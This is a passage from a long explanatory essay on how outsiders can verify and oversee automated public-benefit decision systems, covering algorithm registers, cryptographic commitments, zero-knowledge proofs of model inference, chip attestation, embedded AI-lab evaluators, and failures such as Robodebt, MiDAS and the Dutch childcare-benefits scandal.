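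Public registers of algorithms are an attempt at this, since officials have to fill in an entry whether or not anyone asks. The UK's template has fields for the model's architecture, inputs, outputs and training data, and for the part that people play in the decision. A complete and honest entry would answer most of North's questions, but few offices produced one in the register's early years. The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted 33 records in January 2025, about a year after the government announced that departments must publish them.

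For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central-government organisations what AI they used and compared their answers with the public register. The organisations reported 433 systems, including experiments and abandoned projects. About 5% of these, or roughly 22, were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

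Registration was still largely voluntary for the Dutch organisations then, so a low figure isn't evidence of bad faith. But it does mean that a citizen who searched the register, found nothing and concluded that an office used no AI would usually have been wrong. Both registers also depend on the office recognising that its system belongs there, and a team that thinks of its trained classifier as "just a spreadsheet" won't register it.

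### Two descriptions of one grant system

Here is how the grant office might describe its system on its website:

> The office uses an advanced AI solution to support fast, fair and transparent decisions. Human experts supervise the process at all times, and we continuously improve the technology in line with best practice.

The description fits every system in this story, including the script, the classifier, the LLM and a clerk using a spreadsheet program with an AI button, so no test application could contradict it. "Supervise" could mean that a caseworker reads each letter or only that a manager has a login. The only informative phrase is "continuously improve", which signals that last month's test results may no longer apply.

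The same office could have written this:

> An LLM (Llama 3.1 8B, using version 4 of our instructions, published here) reads each letter and extracts three values: monthly income, whether the applicant has a child, and rent. It does nothing else. A script that our staff wrote (version 2, in use since 1 March) then pays if income is below 1,500 and the applicant either has a child or pays rent above 700. If a letter leaves a value unclear, for instance because a child stays only at weekends, a caseworker sets it. Caseworkers can also overrule the script, and did so in 3% of last year's 20,000 cases. We keep the letter, the three values and the version numbers for six years, and applicants can see their own. We announce changes 14 days ahead. The head of grants is responsible for every decision and hears complaints.

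The description takes about a minute to read, and outsiders can test nearly every sentence in it. An auditor can submit applications from parents with incomes of 1,499 and 1,500 and see whether the decisions differ. If the LLM only extracts three values, a clumsy letter and a fluent one with the same facts should get the same decision. The overruling rate implies about 600 overruled cases, so a regulator who finds only 12 in the records knows that the caseworkers provide little real review, as was true of the reviewer at Revenue NSW. The father whose son stays at weekends learns that he should ask for the caseworker's reasoning, and that looking into the LLM's training data probably won't help him.

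The office may object that applicants will game a published rule. This objection is weak for income and rent limits, which are policy that applicants are entitled to know. It is stronger for fraud checks, because a cheat who knows the threshold can avoid crossing it. But the office can keep the threshold secret and still write: "A classifier trained on 4,000 past investigations also gives each application a fraud score. It uses the three values and the bank account number. A high score sends the case to an investigator and never refuses it automatically." This would help a cheat very little, but an honest applicant whose payment is late would know that an investigator may have the file, and an auditor would know to ask who was investigated in those 4,000 cases.

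## How can a claim about the system be verified without publishing it?

The grant office's longer description gives outsiders plenty to test, but it also mentions a fraud classifier that the office keeps secret. Applicants have only the office's word that the same classifier scores everyone, that it uses only the listed facts, and that nobody changes it between cases.

Computer scientists can prove facts about a program without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is therefore often unnecessary for demonstrating that a process is fair. It proposes using such proofs to establish *procedural regularity*, meaning that the office using the program decided every case under the same announced set of rules. The paper also argues that disclosure is often insufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from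 its code, and the code for a machine-learning model may contain only the training method and not the resulting rule. People who understand a published rule may still not know whether the office used it in their own case.

### Publishing a digest in advance

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any file into a short string, its *digest*. With the common function SHA-256, the digest has 64 characters whether the file holds a four-line script or the weights of an LLM. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. An operator that publishes a digest has therefore *committed* to one file without showing it. The grant office could do it like this:

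1. On 1 March the office puts its script, the classifier's weights and the fraud threshold into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's digest in the official gazette.
3. It records the inputs, the output and the date of every case.
4. In December an inspector receives the file in confidence, recomputes the digest and compares it with the one in the gazette.
5. The inspector runs the file on the recorded inputs and checks that the outputs match.

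The random number stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, if the only secret in the file were a threshold between 1 and 1,000, a cheat could write out all 1,000 possible files, compute their digests and see which one matched the digest in the gazette.

The matching digest proves that the office had fixed this file by 1 March. The office can no longer invent a new policy for each refusal letter, as the dishonest one did with its two neighbours. Rerunning 20,000 cases through a script and a small classifier takes seconds. But the inspector reruns only what the office recorded, and an office that used a different program could have written its records to fit the committed one. Applicants have to trust both the inspector and the records. (A smart contract needs no commitment of this kind, because anyone can read the code at its address.)

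An LLM's output is harder to reproduce. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that it ordinarily depends on details such as how many requests the server handles together, which affect rounding in the model's calculations. One changed word can then alter everything after it, so an honest office could fail the inspector's check for that reason alone.

Commitments also help when a decision involves chance. If the office could fund only half the eligible applicants, it could commit to the list of names and a secret random number, then combine that number with the result of a public lottery held the next day. Neither the office nor the applicants could control who was chosen. Kroll and colleagues use the US diversity visa lottery as their main example of a process that agencies could redesign with such tools.

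### Proving that an output came from the committed model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets applicants check a decision without an inspector. It is a file that anyone can check with software to confirm that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. If the office used the secret logistic classifier to decide grants, the statement for our applicant would be "There are weights that match the digest of 1 March, and with those weights the output for income 1,450, no child and rent 720 is 'pay'."

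It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but randomness makes it possible. LLMs spend most of their effort multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the office says that A times B equals C:

```
A = | 2  1 |    B = | 1  4 |    C = | 4  9 |
    | 0  3 |        | 2  1 |        | 6  3 |
```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. Putting them through B gives 1×5 + 4×7 = 33 and 2×5 + 1×7 = 17. Putting 33 and 17 through A gives 83 and 51. If C is right, putting 5 and 7 straight through C must give the same pair, and it does, since 4×5 + 9×7 = 83 and 6×5 + 3×7 = 51. If the office had changed the 9 to an 8, C would have given 76 instead of 83. A false C passes only if it gives the same results as A and B for the random numbers chosen, which is very unlikely when the checker draws them from billions of possibilities after seeing C. For matrices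 with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The matrices are still visible here. Modern proof systems hide them with the help of a related technique called *sumcheck*. A series of random challenges reduces a claim about the whole calculation to a claim about a few random mixtures of the weights and intermediate results. The prover discloses only these mixtures, masked with random values so that they reveal nothing about the originals, and shows that they agree with the commitment. A hash function generates the challenges from the proof itself, so the office can't choose them and doesn't need to be online when somebody checks the proof.

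The checking software needs a specification of the calculation it is checking, including the number of layers in the model, their widths and the order of operations. The weights are numbers that go into that calculation, so the prover can mask them. The architecture determines the equations, so hiding it would require proving a larger, general-purpose calculation that could represent many different models. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also wants to hide the number of layers and the rest of the structure, but leaves part of that to future work.

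This limitation helps an outsider who wants to know what kind of system the office uses, because the office has to disclose "a logistic formula with three inputs" before anyone can check a proof. The disclosure describes the calculation but not where its numbers came from. An office could type the grant rule into a small neural network by hand, with the weights 2, 1 and 1, and truthfully prove that the outputs came from a neural network. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards proofs of training, which would address the origin of the weights. The part of its proof that it timed took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters and a challenge of 512 tokens.

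A proof of inference also doesn't show how a decision was made. Song points out that such a proof establishes that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine performed it. A clerk could decide every case by hand, and the office could produce the proofs later, as long as the committed model gave the same answers.

### The cost of a proof

In November 2025 *DiFR* (2025) still called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for LLM services, citing an estimate of 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens. A year later the times look very different:

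| System | Model and parameters | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and others' compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | one inference | 388 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

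*DiFR* gives the compiler's time, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's, and Infobae reports VerInf's. FlashProve's nine seconds is a batch average, at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. Its model also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

At that rate, proving 20,000 grant decisions of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 a little over two days. With Sable, Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving a year's decisions would cost about $1,280. Costs are higher for large services. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary serving. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary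 processor with 24 threads.

These systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which gives somewhat different answers from the version people normally use. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of FlashProve's model matched the whole-number version's top-ranked word at every position. The office would therefore have to use the whole-number version for its decisions. This might not reduce performance much, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

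Song tries to avoid the substitute model by checking a random sample of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. That tolerance makes sense for catching a company that secretly sends customers to a cheaper model, because nearly the whole calculation would then be wrong. The check would be useless for a grant decision, which an official can turn from "pay" to "refuse" by changing one word. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks a single token by default, which would be enough to prove a one-word verdict but not the reasons in the letter.

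Some fast proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, or one year of grant decisions. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof can't hide what the decisions reveal. If the office published its classifier's probabilities, four applications would still be enough to recover the formula.

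Someone who checks a proof doesn't have to trust the office about the calculation, but must still trust the cryptography and the software. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, formal protocol and working code may not match in every detail, according to Help Net Security. Somebody must also connect the digest to a named model. For an open model such as Qwen, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's commitment. For a closed model, an evaluator who tested it could confirm the digest, and customers could then check that they receive the same model. A statistical comparison with a reference copy gives weaker evidence because it detects only differences that show up in the answers.

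### A signature from the chip

If applicants trust the machine that runs the program, they don't need a proof of every multiplication. Some processors can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement about the program they are running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the office starts its program, the chip computes the program's digest and closes the program's memory to everyone else, including the office's own administrators.
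3. An applicant's software sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the digest, which shows that the signature isn't an old one.
4. The software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the digest against the one in the gazette.

This works for a script, a classifier or an LLM, and the program runs at close to its normal speed. Anthropic describes similar tools, called "confidential inference", which keep data readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

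Attestation can also show what is using a signing key. When a contract pays out on the signature of a key K, the blockchain doesn't show whether a clerk, a script or an LLM used the key. But if the attested program creates K inside the chip, and its code contains no way to export K, only that program can sign with it.

Developers have used the same idea to show that a program ran a social-media account without human access. In October 2024 a team from Nous Research and Flashbots gave control of an X account to an LLM agent running inside such a chip. The program changed the passwords for the account and its linked email address, and did not reveal the new ones during the experiment. This showed that the developers could not log in and write the posts themselves. However, they had written the program's instructions, and X could have reset the account's password at any time.

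The signature covers only what runs inside the chip. If the office's attested script sends each letter to an LLM at another company, the signature identifies the script but not the LLM. Song points out that attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to snooping. Attacks published in 2025 weakened trust in such chips. The office is also hard to guard against because the machine is in its own server room.

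### An inspector who keeps the secrets

An operator can instead show its system to a few people who promise confidentiality. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need this kind of access, because auditors who can only send queries can't test the system's parts separately and tend to find the failures they thought to look for. An auditor who has an LLM's weights can calculate which changes to a letter would push the decision towards "refuse" and test those letters directly. If the system is a script, reading the code may reveal within minutes a condition that random queries would probably miss, such as a refusal for one rare combination of answers.

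Queries at least test the system as it behaves in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, while a file from the office may not be the one in use. A sensible inspection would therefore use both:

1. An independent audit office appoints two inspectors and agrees with the grant office on what they may publish.
2. They read the script, the classifier, any instructions to an LLM and the record of changes, and they interview caseworkers.
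3. They compare the program on the live server with the published digest, and send test applications through the ordinary form.
4. They report which components the system has, what each one decides and what they could not examine. They keep the fraud threshold to themselves.

The inspectors' report can show what kind of system the office runs, at least on the days of the visit. Applicants have to trust the inspectors' competence and independence, and the terms they work under.

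Those terms became disputed in late 2026, when two leading AI companies gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic said in October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

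METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says the architecture is withheld because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may share it after internal approval if an assessment really needs it. FlashProve hides a model's weights but discloses its architecture, so Anthropic could not use the present form of FlashProve on Claude without publishing the architecture, which it normally withholds even from METR.

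Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. METR itself had worked under stricter terms with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in June.

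OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

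Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams in many cases. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

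Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, objects that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, while these evaluators can only investigate and report. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. The power to stop an activity matters less than the right to publish if the goal is only to learn what kind of system makes the decisions. An inspector with that right can report that the decisions come from a script, even without the power to change it.

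### From the proved output to the letter

An unfair rule can pass these technical checks. The office could commit to the script that demands a higher rent from foreign nationals, prove that each decision follows from it, and run it on an attested chip. An inspector would probably notice the test for nationality, but the digest, the proof and the chip's signature would confirm only that the office had applied its own rule. Kroll and colleagues say that consistent rules are not necessarily good policy.

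They add that similar techniques can show that a rule ignores a particular fact, such as race. The office could prove, for example, that nationality is not among the fraud classifier's inputs. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. The office's classifier learned from 4,000 past investigations. If investigators had mostly checked people from one district, the classifier could learn to flag people from that district by their bank account numbers, which in many countries include a branch code. Even with a valid proof that the office ran this classifier correctly, people from the district would still face more investigations.

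A proof also covers only what the program computes. The office could prove that the committed model returned "pay" for our applicant and then send her a refusal. It could also prove a calculation on the wrong figures, or run the model only for people who ask for proof. To prevent this, each letter should state the figures, the decision and the version number, so that the applicant's software can compare them with the proof.

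The office can also commit to the letters. It computes a digest of each one, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one is left, which it publishes. An applicant needs at most 15 other digests to show that her letter is among a year's 20,000, because 2^15 is 32,768. An inspector can rerun every case on that list, compare the results with payments from the office's bank account, and ask applicants for the letters they received. If 1% of letters differ from the list, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

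The data entered into the system needs a separate check. If a caseworker enters "child: no" for the father whose son stays at weekends, the proof, the signature and the letter will all show the same refusal. An inspector would have to read his application to check the entry.

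## Why does oversight need to know the kind of system?

An inspector who finds a wrong figure in an applicant's file has to work out how it got there, who else is affected and how to correct it. The answers depend on whether the office runs a script, a smart contract, a classifier or an LLM. Critics think the kind of system matters little, because hundreds of thousands of people have wrongly lost money under very simple rules.

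### One weekly rent in four systems

A childless man earns 1,450 a month and pays 180 a week in rent. That comes to 9,360 a year, or 780 a month, so he qualifies for the hardship grant. The office treats 180 as his monthly rent and refuses him.

Suppose the office uses the four-line script, and its form has a menu for "weekly" or "monthly" that the programmer forgot to connect. An inspector who reads the code can see that the script ignores the menu, and can confirm it with two test applications that differ only in the menu. The inspector can also work out from the code exactly whom the error affects. A weekly rent of 162 or more comes to over 700 a month, so the script wrongly refuses anyone with an income below 1,500, no child and a weekly rent between 162 and 700. The office can find all of these people with one search of the records and correct the script by adding one line.

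A smart contract with the same rule takes `rent` as a whole number, with nothing to show whether it is weekly or monthly. Given a rent of 180 and no child, it correctly refuses. The person who submitted the figure made the mistake, so the inspector can't find it by reading the contract. The blockchain may list every refusal at a low rent, but the inspector needs the original applications to see which rents were weekly.

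The logistic classifier can go wrong at the same point. A rent of 180 gives the man a score of −1.78 instead of 0.62, and the office can fix that by converting the figure first. An error in the training data is much worse. Imagine that caseworkers used to convert weekly rents in their heads and decide correctly, but typed the unconverted figure into the record. The records then contain many people who seem to pay 180 a month and got a grant anyway. Rent looks less important than it was, and the fitting procedure might produce this formula (with made-up numbers again):

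score = 13 − 0.01 × income + 3 × (1 if the applicant has a child, otherwise 0) + 0.002 × rent

Our first applicant, with an income of 1,450 and a rent of 720, pays monthly and filled in everything correctly. The way clerks recorded other people's rents lowers her score from 0.38 to −0.06, so she loses her grant. A childless applicant with an income of 1,310 and a rent of 200 now gets one. The code has no errors to fix, so the office has to find the old letters, correct the rents, retrain the classifier and repeat all the tests, because retraining can also change decisions that had nothing to do with weekly rents.

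An LLM that reads letters will usually convert "180 a week" to a monthly figure correctly. It may get "my rent is 180 and the landlord collects it on Fridays" wrong, perhaps only in some runs. Adding a sentence about weekly rents to the instructions will probably help. But nobody can tell from that sentence how many errors remain, or whether the model will now also convert a monthly rent because the letter mentions a weekday. That error would turn a monthly rent of 170 into 737, which qualifies.

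Here are the four systems compared on six things an overseer may need to do:

| Task | Script | Smart contract | Trained classifier | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logic | find the line about rent | same, in public code | read a short formula; a large network's weights explain little | read the instructions; the weights explain little |
| Test it | a few chosen applications | same, on a private copy | compare decisions with correctly recorded cases | send hundreds of letters in varied wording |
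| Give reasons | "we took your rent as 180" | same, if the inputs are on the blockchain | a score and the factors behind it | generated text that may omit the real cause |
| Correct an error | edit a line | deploy new code, or upgrade if the contract allows it | correct the records and retrain | change the instructions or the model |
| Notice a change | compare versions of the code | watch the public record | compare digests of the weights | compare versions, and resend the same letters regularly |
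| Stop it | switch it off; clerks apply the rule by hand | use a pause function, if it has one | switch it off; clerks may have no written rule | switch it off; clerks read the letters |

The reasons in a decision letter matter because applicants find many errors themselves. The man who reads "we took your rent as 180 a month" can tell the office if that is wrong. The first applicant can't catch the error in her case this way, because the figures in her letter are correct and the wrong ones are in other people's files.

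An error that is easy to correct can still last for years. In 2022 Australia changed its law so that an official had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling their income support for missing a required activity. Nobody built that step into the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on something else, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that 9,642 people were affected.

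Officials had wrongly assumed that the people who drafted the law knew how the software worked. An auditor who knew that the software ran on coded rules could have asked which part of the code carried out the new requirement and learned that none did.

### What a complete check covers

An inspector can check a small script's rules as well as look for suspicious lines. The grant's decision tree has four leaves: it refuses anyone with an income of 1,500 or more, and below that it pays anyone with a child, pays anyone else whose rent is above 700, and refuses the rest. The inspector can check every possible case by comparing these four leaves with the published policy, without submitting any test applications.

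The script with the weekly-rent error could pass this check. It compares its rent value with 700, as the policy requires, but that value is wrong for some applicants. So the inspector also has to trace each figure back to the form.

No general method can check every program this completely. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The reason is fairly simple. Suppose an inspector had a tool that could always tell whether a program follows the grant policy, and gave it this one:

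```
run(A)                  # any other program; ignore its output
apply_grant_policy()
```

If A finishes, this program then follows the policy for everyone, but if A runs forever, nobody gets a decision. The tool can't exist, because its verdict would reveal whether A finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, so an inspector can still answer many questions about its text. A search can show whether the code contains the word "nationality", but whether nationality ever affects a decision is a question about behaviour, and the program may use a different name or a stand-in such as place of birth. The theorem also doesn't prevent an inspector from proving facts about a particular program. An overseer can make such proofs much easier by requiring offices to write eligibility rules in a restricted form,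 for instance without loops. The grant tree has no loops, and every path through it ends after at most three tests.

A smart contract may contain loops, but every run ends because continuing uses up the transaction's limited gas. If the gas runs out before the run finishes, the transaction fails. A checker could in principle follow every run to its end, but there are far too many possible inputs. In the grant contract, two whole numbers and one yes/no value allow 2^513 combinations. Checking tools instead reason about whole ranges of inputs at once, as the four comparisons do. This works well for short contracts, but large contracts that call other contracts are much harder to check.

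### What weights and samples leave open

The new logistic formula is just as easy to check. For a childless applicant, it approves payment when income is below 1,300 + 0.2 × rent, and the inspector can work out exactly where that differs from the policy. But the formula doesn't show why the weight on rent is 0.002, so the inspector needs the old applications to find out.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code of a system that scored welfare recipients in a European city for fraud risk. With these, its reporters could examine how the model worked internally instead of only studying its outputs.

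An inspector with an LLM's weights still could not turn them into a list of who gets paid. The methods that convert small neural networks into equivalent trees don't extend to billions of weights and free text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have made progress in explaining individual answers. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the internal steps behind particular outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such a trace might show how the model turned "180 a week" into 780 in one letter. It would not guarantee that the model handles the letter about the landlord and Fridays correctly, while checking the script's four leaves covers everyone.

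The overseer of an LLM therefore has to rely mostly on samples. If 300 randomly chosen letters produce no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 1%. But if only 5% of applicants pay rent weekly, about 15 of those letters mention a weekly rent, and 15 correct readings are compatible with an error rate of up to about 18% for those applicants. To bring that figure below 1%, the tester needs 300 correctly read letters about weekly rents, and must first suspect that weekly rents cause errors. The result also applies only to letters worded like those in the sample, and to the model as it was on the day of the test.

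### The case that technique doesn't matter

People who doubt that the kind of system matters can point to Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Like the grant office, it got a period of time wrong. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the financial year, then compared the average with what they had reported while receiving payments.

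For example, someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the second half. Their income for the year is 26,000, which averages out to 1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which they earned nothing. The scheme would count this as hidden income for each fortnight on benefits and raise a debt. It also left the person to prove otherwise, as the critic Townsend points out in the legal magazine LSJ.

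Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after a court had found it unlawful. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

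The harm came from averaging, a single division that anyone could understand. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about it in 2017 without needing better access to the code. The scheme ran for years afterwards because nobody had both the power and the will to stop it.

Michigan's unemployment fraud detection system, MiDAS, is another example of conventional software that did great harm. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, 93% of the accusations were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The rate for all the cases could differ, since the reviewed ones may not have been typical. Counts of people wrongly accused include at least 20,000 (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*), more than 34,000 (Charette, 2018) and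 about 40,000 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

Government Technology reports that records point to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. It ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. People lost benefits and wages, and some lost their homes. When lawyers asked for evidence of the alleged fraud, the agency had none, according to Carr. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those accused.

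The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved machine learning. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that each application received points for several dozen risk factors, and that officials reviewed the applications with the highest totals. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government denied that this made nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty disagrees because non-citizens got higher scores. People with low incomes also got higher scores, and NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the algorithm had learned the warning signs by itself.

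Yet much of the harm in the Netherlands came from handwritten rules and human choices. The authority could reclaim all of a family's benefits because of a missing signature. If someone it had labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, it automatically treated them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. After suspicions arose about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials searched their database for applicants with that nationality and investigated all 6,047. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of a scandal that affected tens of thousands of parents and children.

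Even the model's secrecy had little to do with machine learning. Officials received a high score without any reason for it, so they couldn't tell parents what had raised suspicion. But the score was a total of points, so the authority could have printed the five largest items beside each score.

In a more recent dispute, officials have used the kind of system as a defence. Since November 2025 an algorithm has set the level of government-funded home care for older Australians. An assessor interviews the person but can't override the result. The health department insists that the tool is rule-based, not AI, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls this beside the point. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, the department made the same objection to a headline and said that the tool's rules are in section 81-10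 of the Aged Care Rules 2025.

Publishing the tool in a legal code didn't make it understandable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, called it a "black box" in a report, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. The department had published some of the calculation rules only on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically sound.

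Reviews of individual decisions give some idea of how often the tool is wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had finalised 606 review requests by early June 2026. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so 59% of these 224 reviews led to a change. Most of the other requests had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so the tool's overall error rate could be much lower.

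These cases are good evidence against a law that covers only machine learning, since it would not have covered Robodebt and probably not MiDAS. They give less support to the idea that the technique doesn't matter once an investigation begins. A single worked example is enough to show Robodebt's mistake. Reading MiDAS's rules might have revealed nothing, because the rules may have been sensible and the data incomplete. In the Dutch case, an investigator would need the scores broken down by income and citizenship, and the past decisions the model learned from. An overseer who investigated all three the same way would probably miss something in at least one.

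### Readable models, and trees nobody can read

Some researchers want offices to avoid the problem by choosing models that people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, who later challenged the published description of COMPAS, argues for models that are interpretable from the start. She says that adding explanations to an opaque model tends to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It argues that developers should always try to build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, and that most don't try.

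This is surely right for the hardship grant, since a four-leaf tree gives exactly the decisions that the policy requires. It is harder to apply to letters. A readable formula can use the rent once someone has found it, but it cannot extract the rent from a paragraph about a landlord who comes on Fridays. A hybrid avoids this problem if the LLM only extracts the rent and the office shows the applicant the figure.

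In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton questions the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton adds, in a passage that *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) quotes, that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. An inspector who spent one minute on each leaf of a tree with 10,000 leaves would need 167 hours, or about a month of office work, and would hardly remember the first leaves by the end.

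Small trees can mislead as well. If the office's tree tests the rent first, a parent with a rent of 750 and an income of 1,600 follows the path "rent above 700, income not below 1,500" and is refused. A letter that gives this path as the reason may make the parent think the rent mattered, but nobody with that income gets a grant at any rent. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that such paths can contain any number of irrelevant conditions, and describes algorithms that remove them.

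Lipton and Rudin disagree less than they appear to. Lipton's examples show that a decision tree isn't always readable. Rudin recommends models deliberately built to be readable. An overseer who accepts both arguments should ask to see the tree and count its leaves, because a tree with too many is hard to read.

A huge decision tree may be no easier to understand than a neural network and still be much easier to check against a written rule. A computer can compare all 10,000 leaves of a tree with the grant policy almost instantly and list every case where they disagree. No one can yet do this for an LLM that reads letters. The check works only if a written rule exists. A fraud model can't be checked this way, because no policy lists which applicants are fraudsters.

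### Whether to inspect, and how

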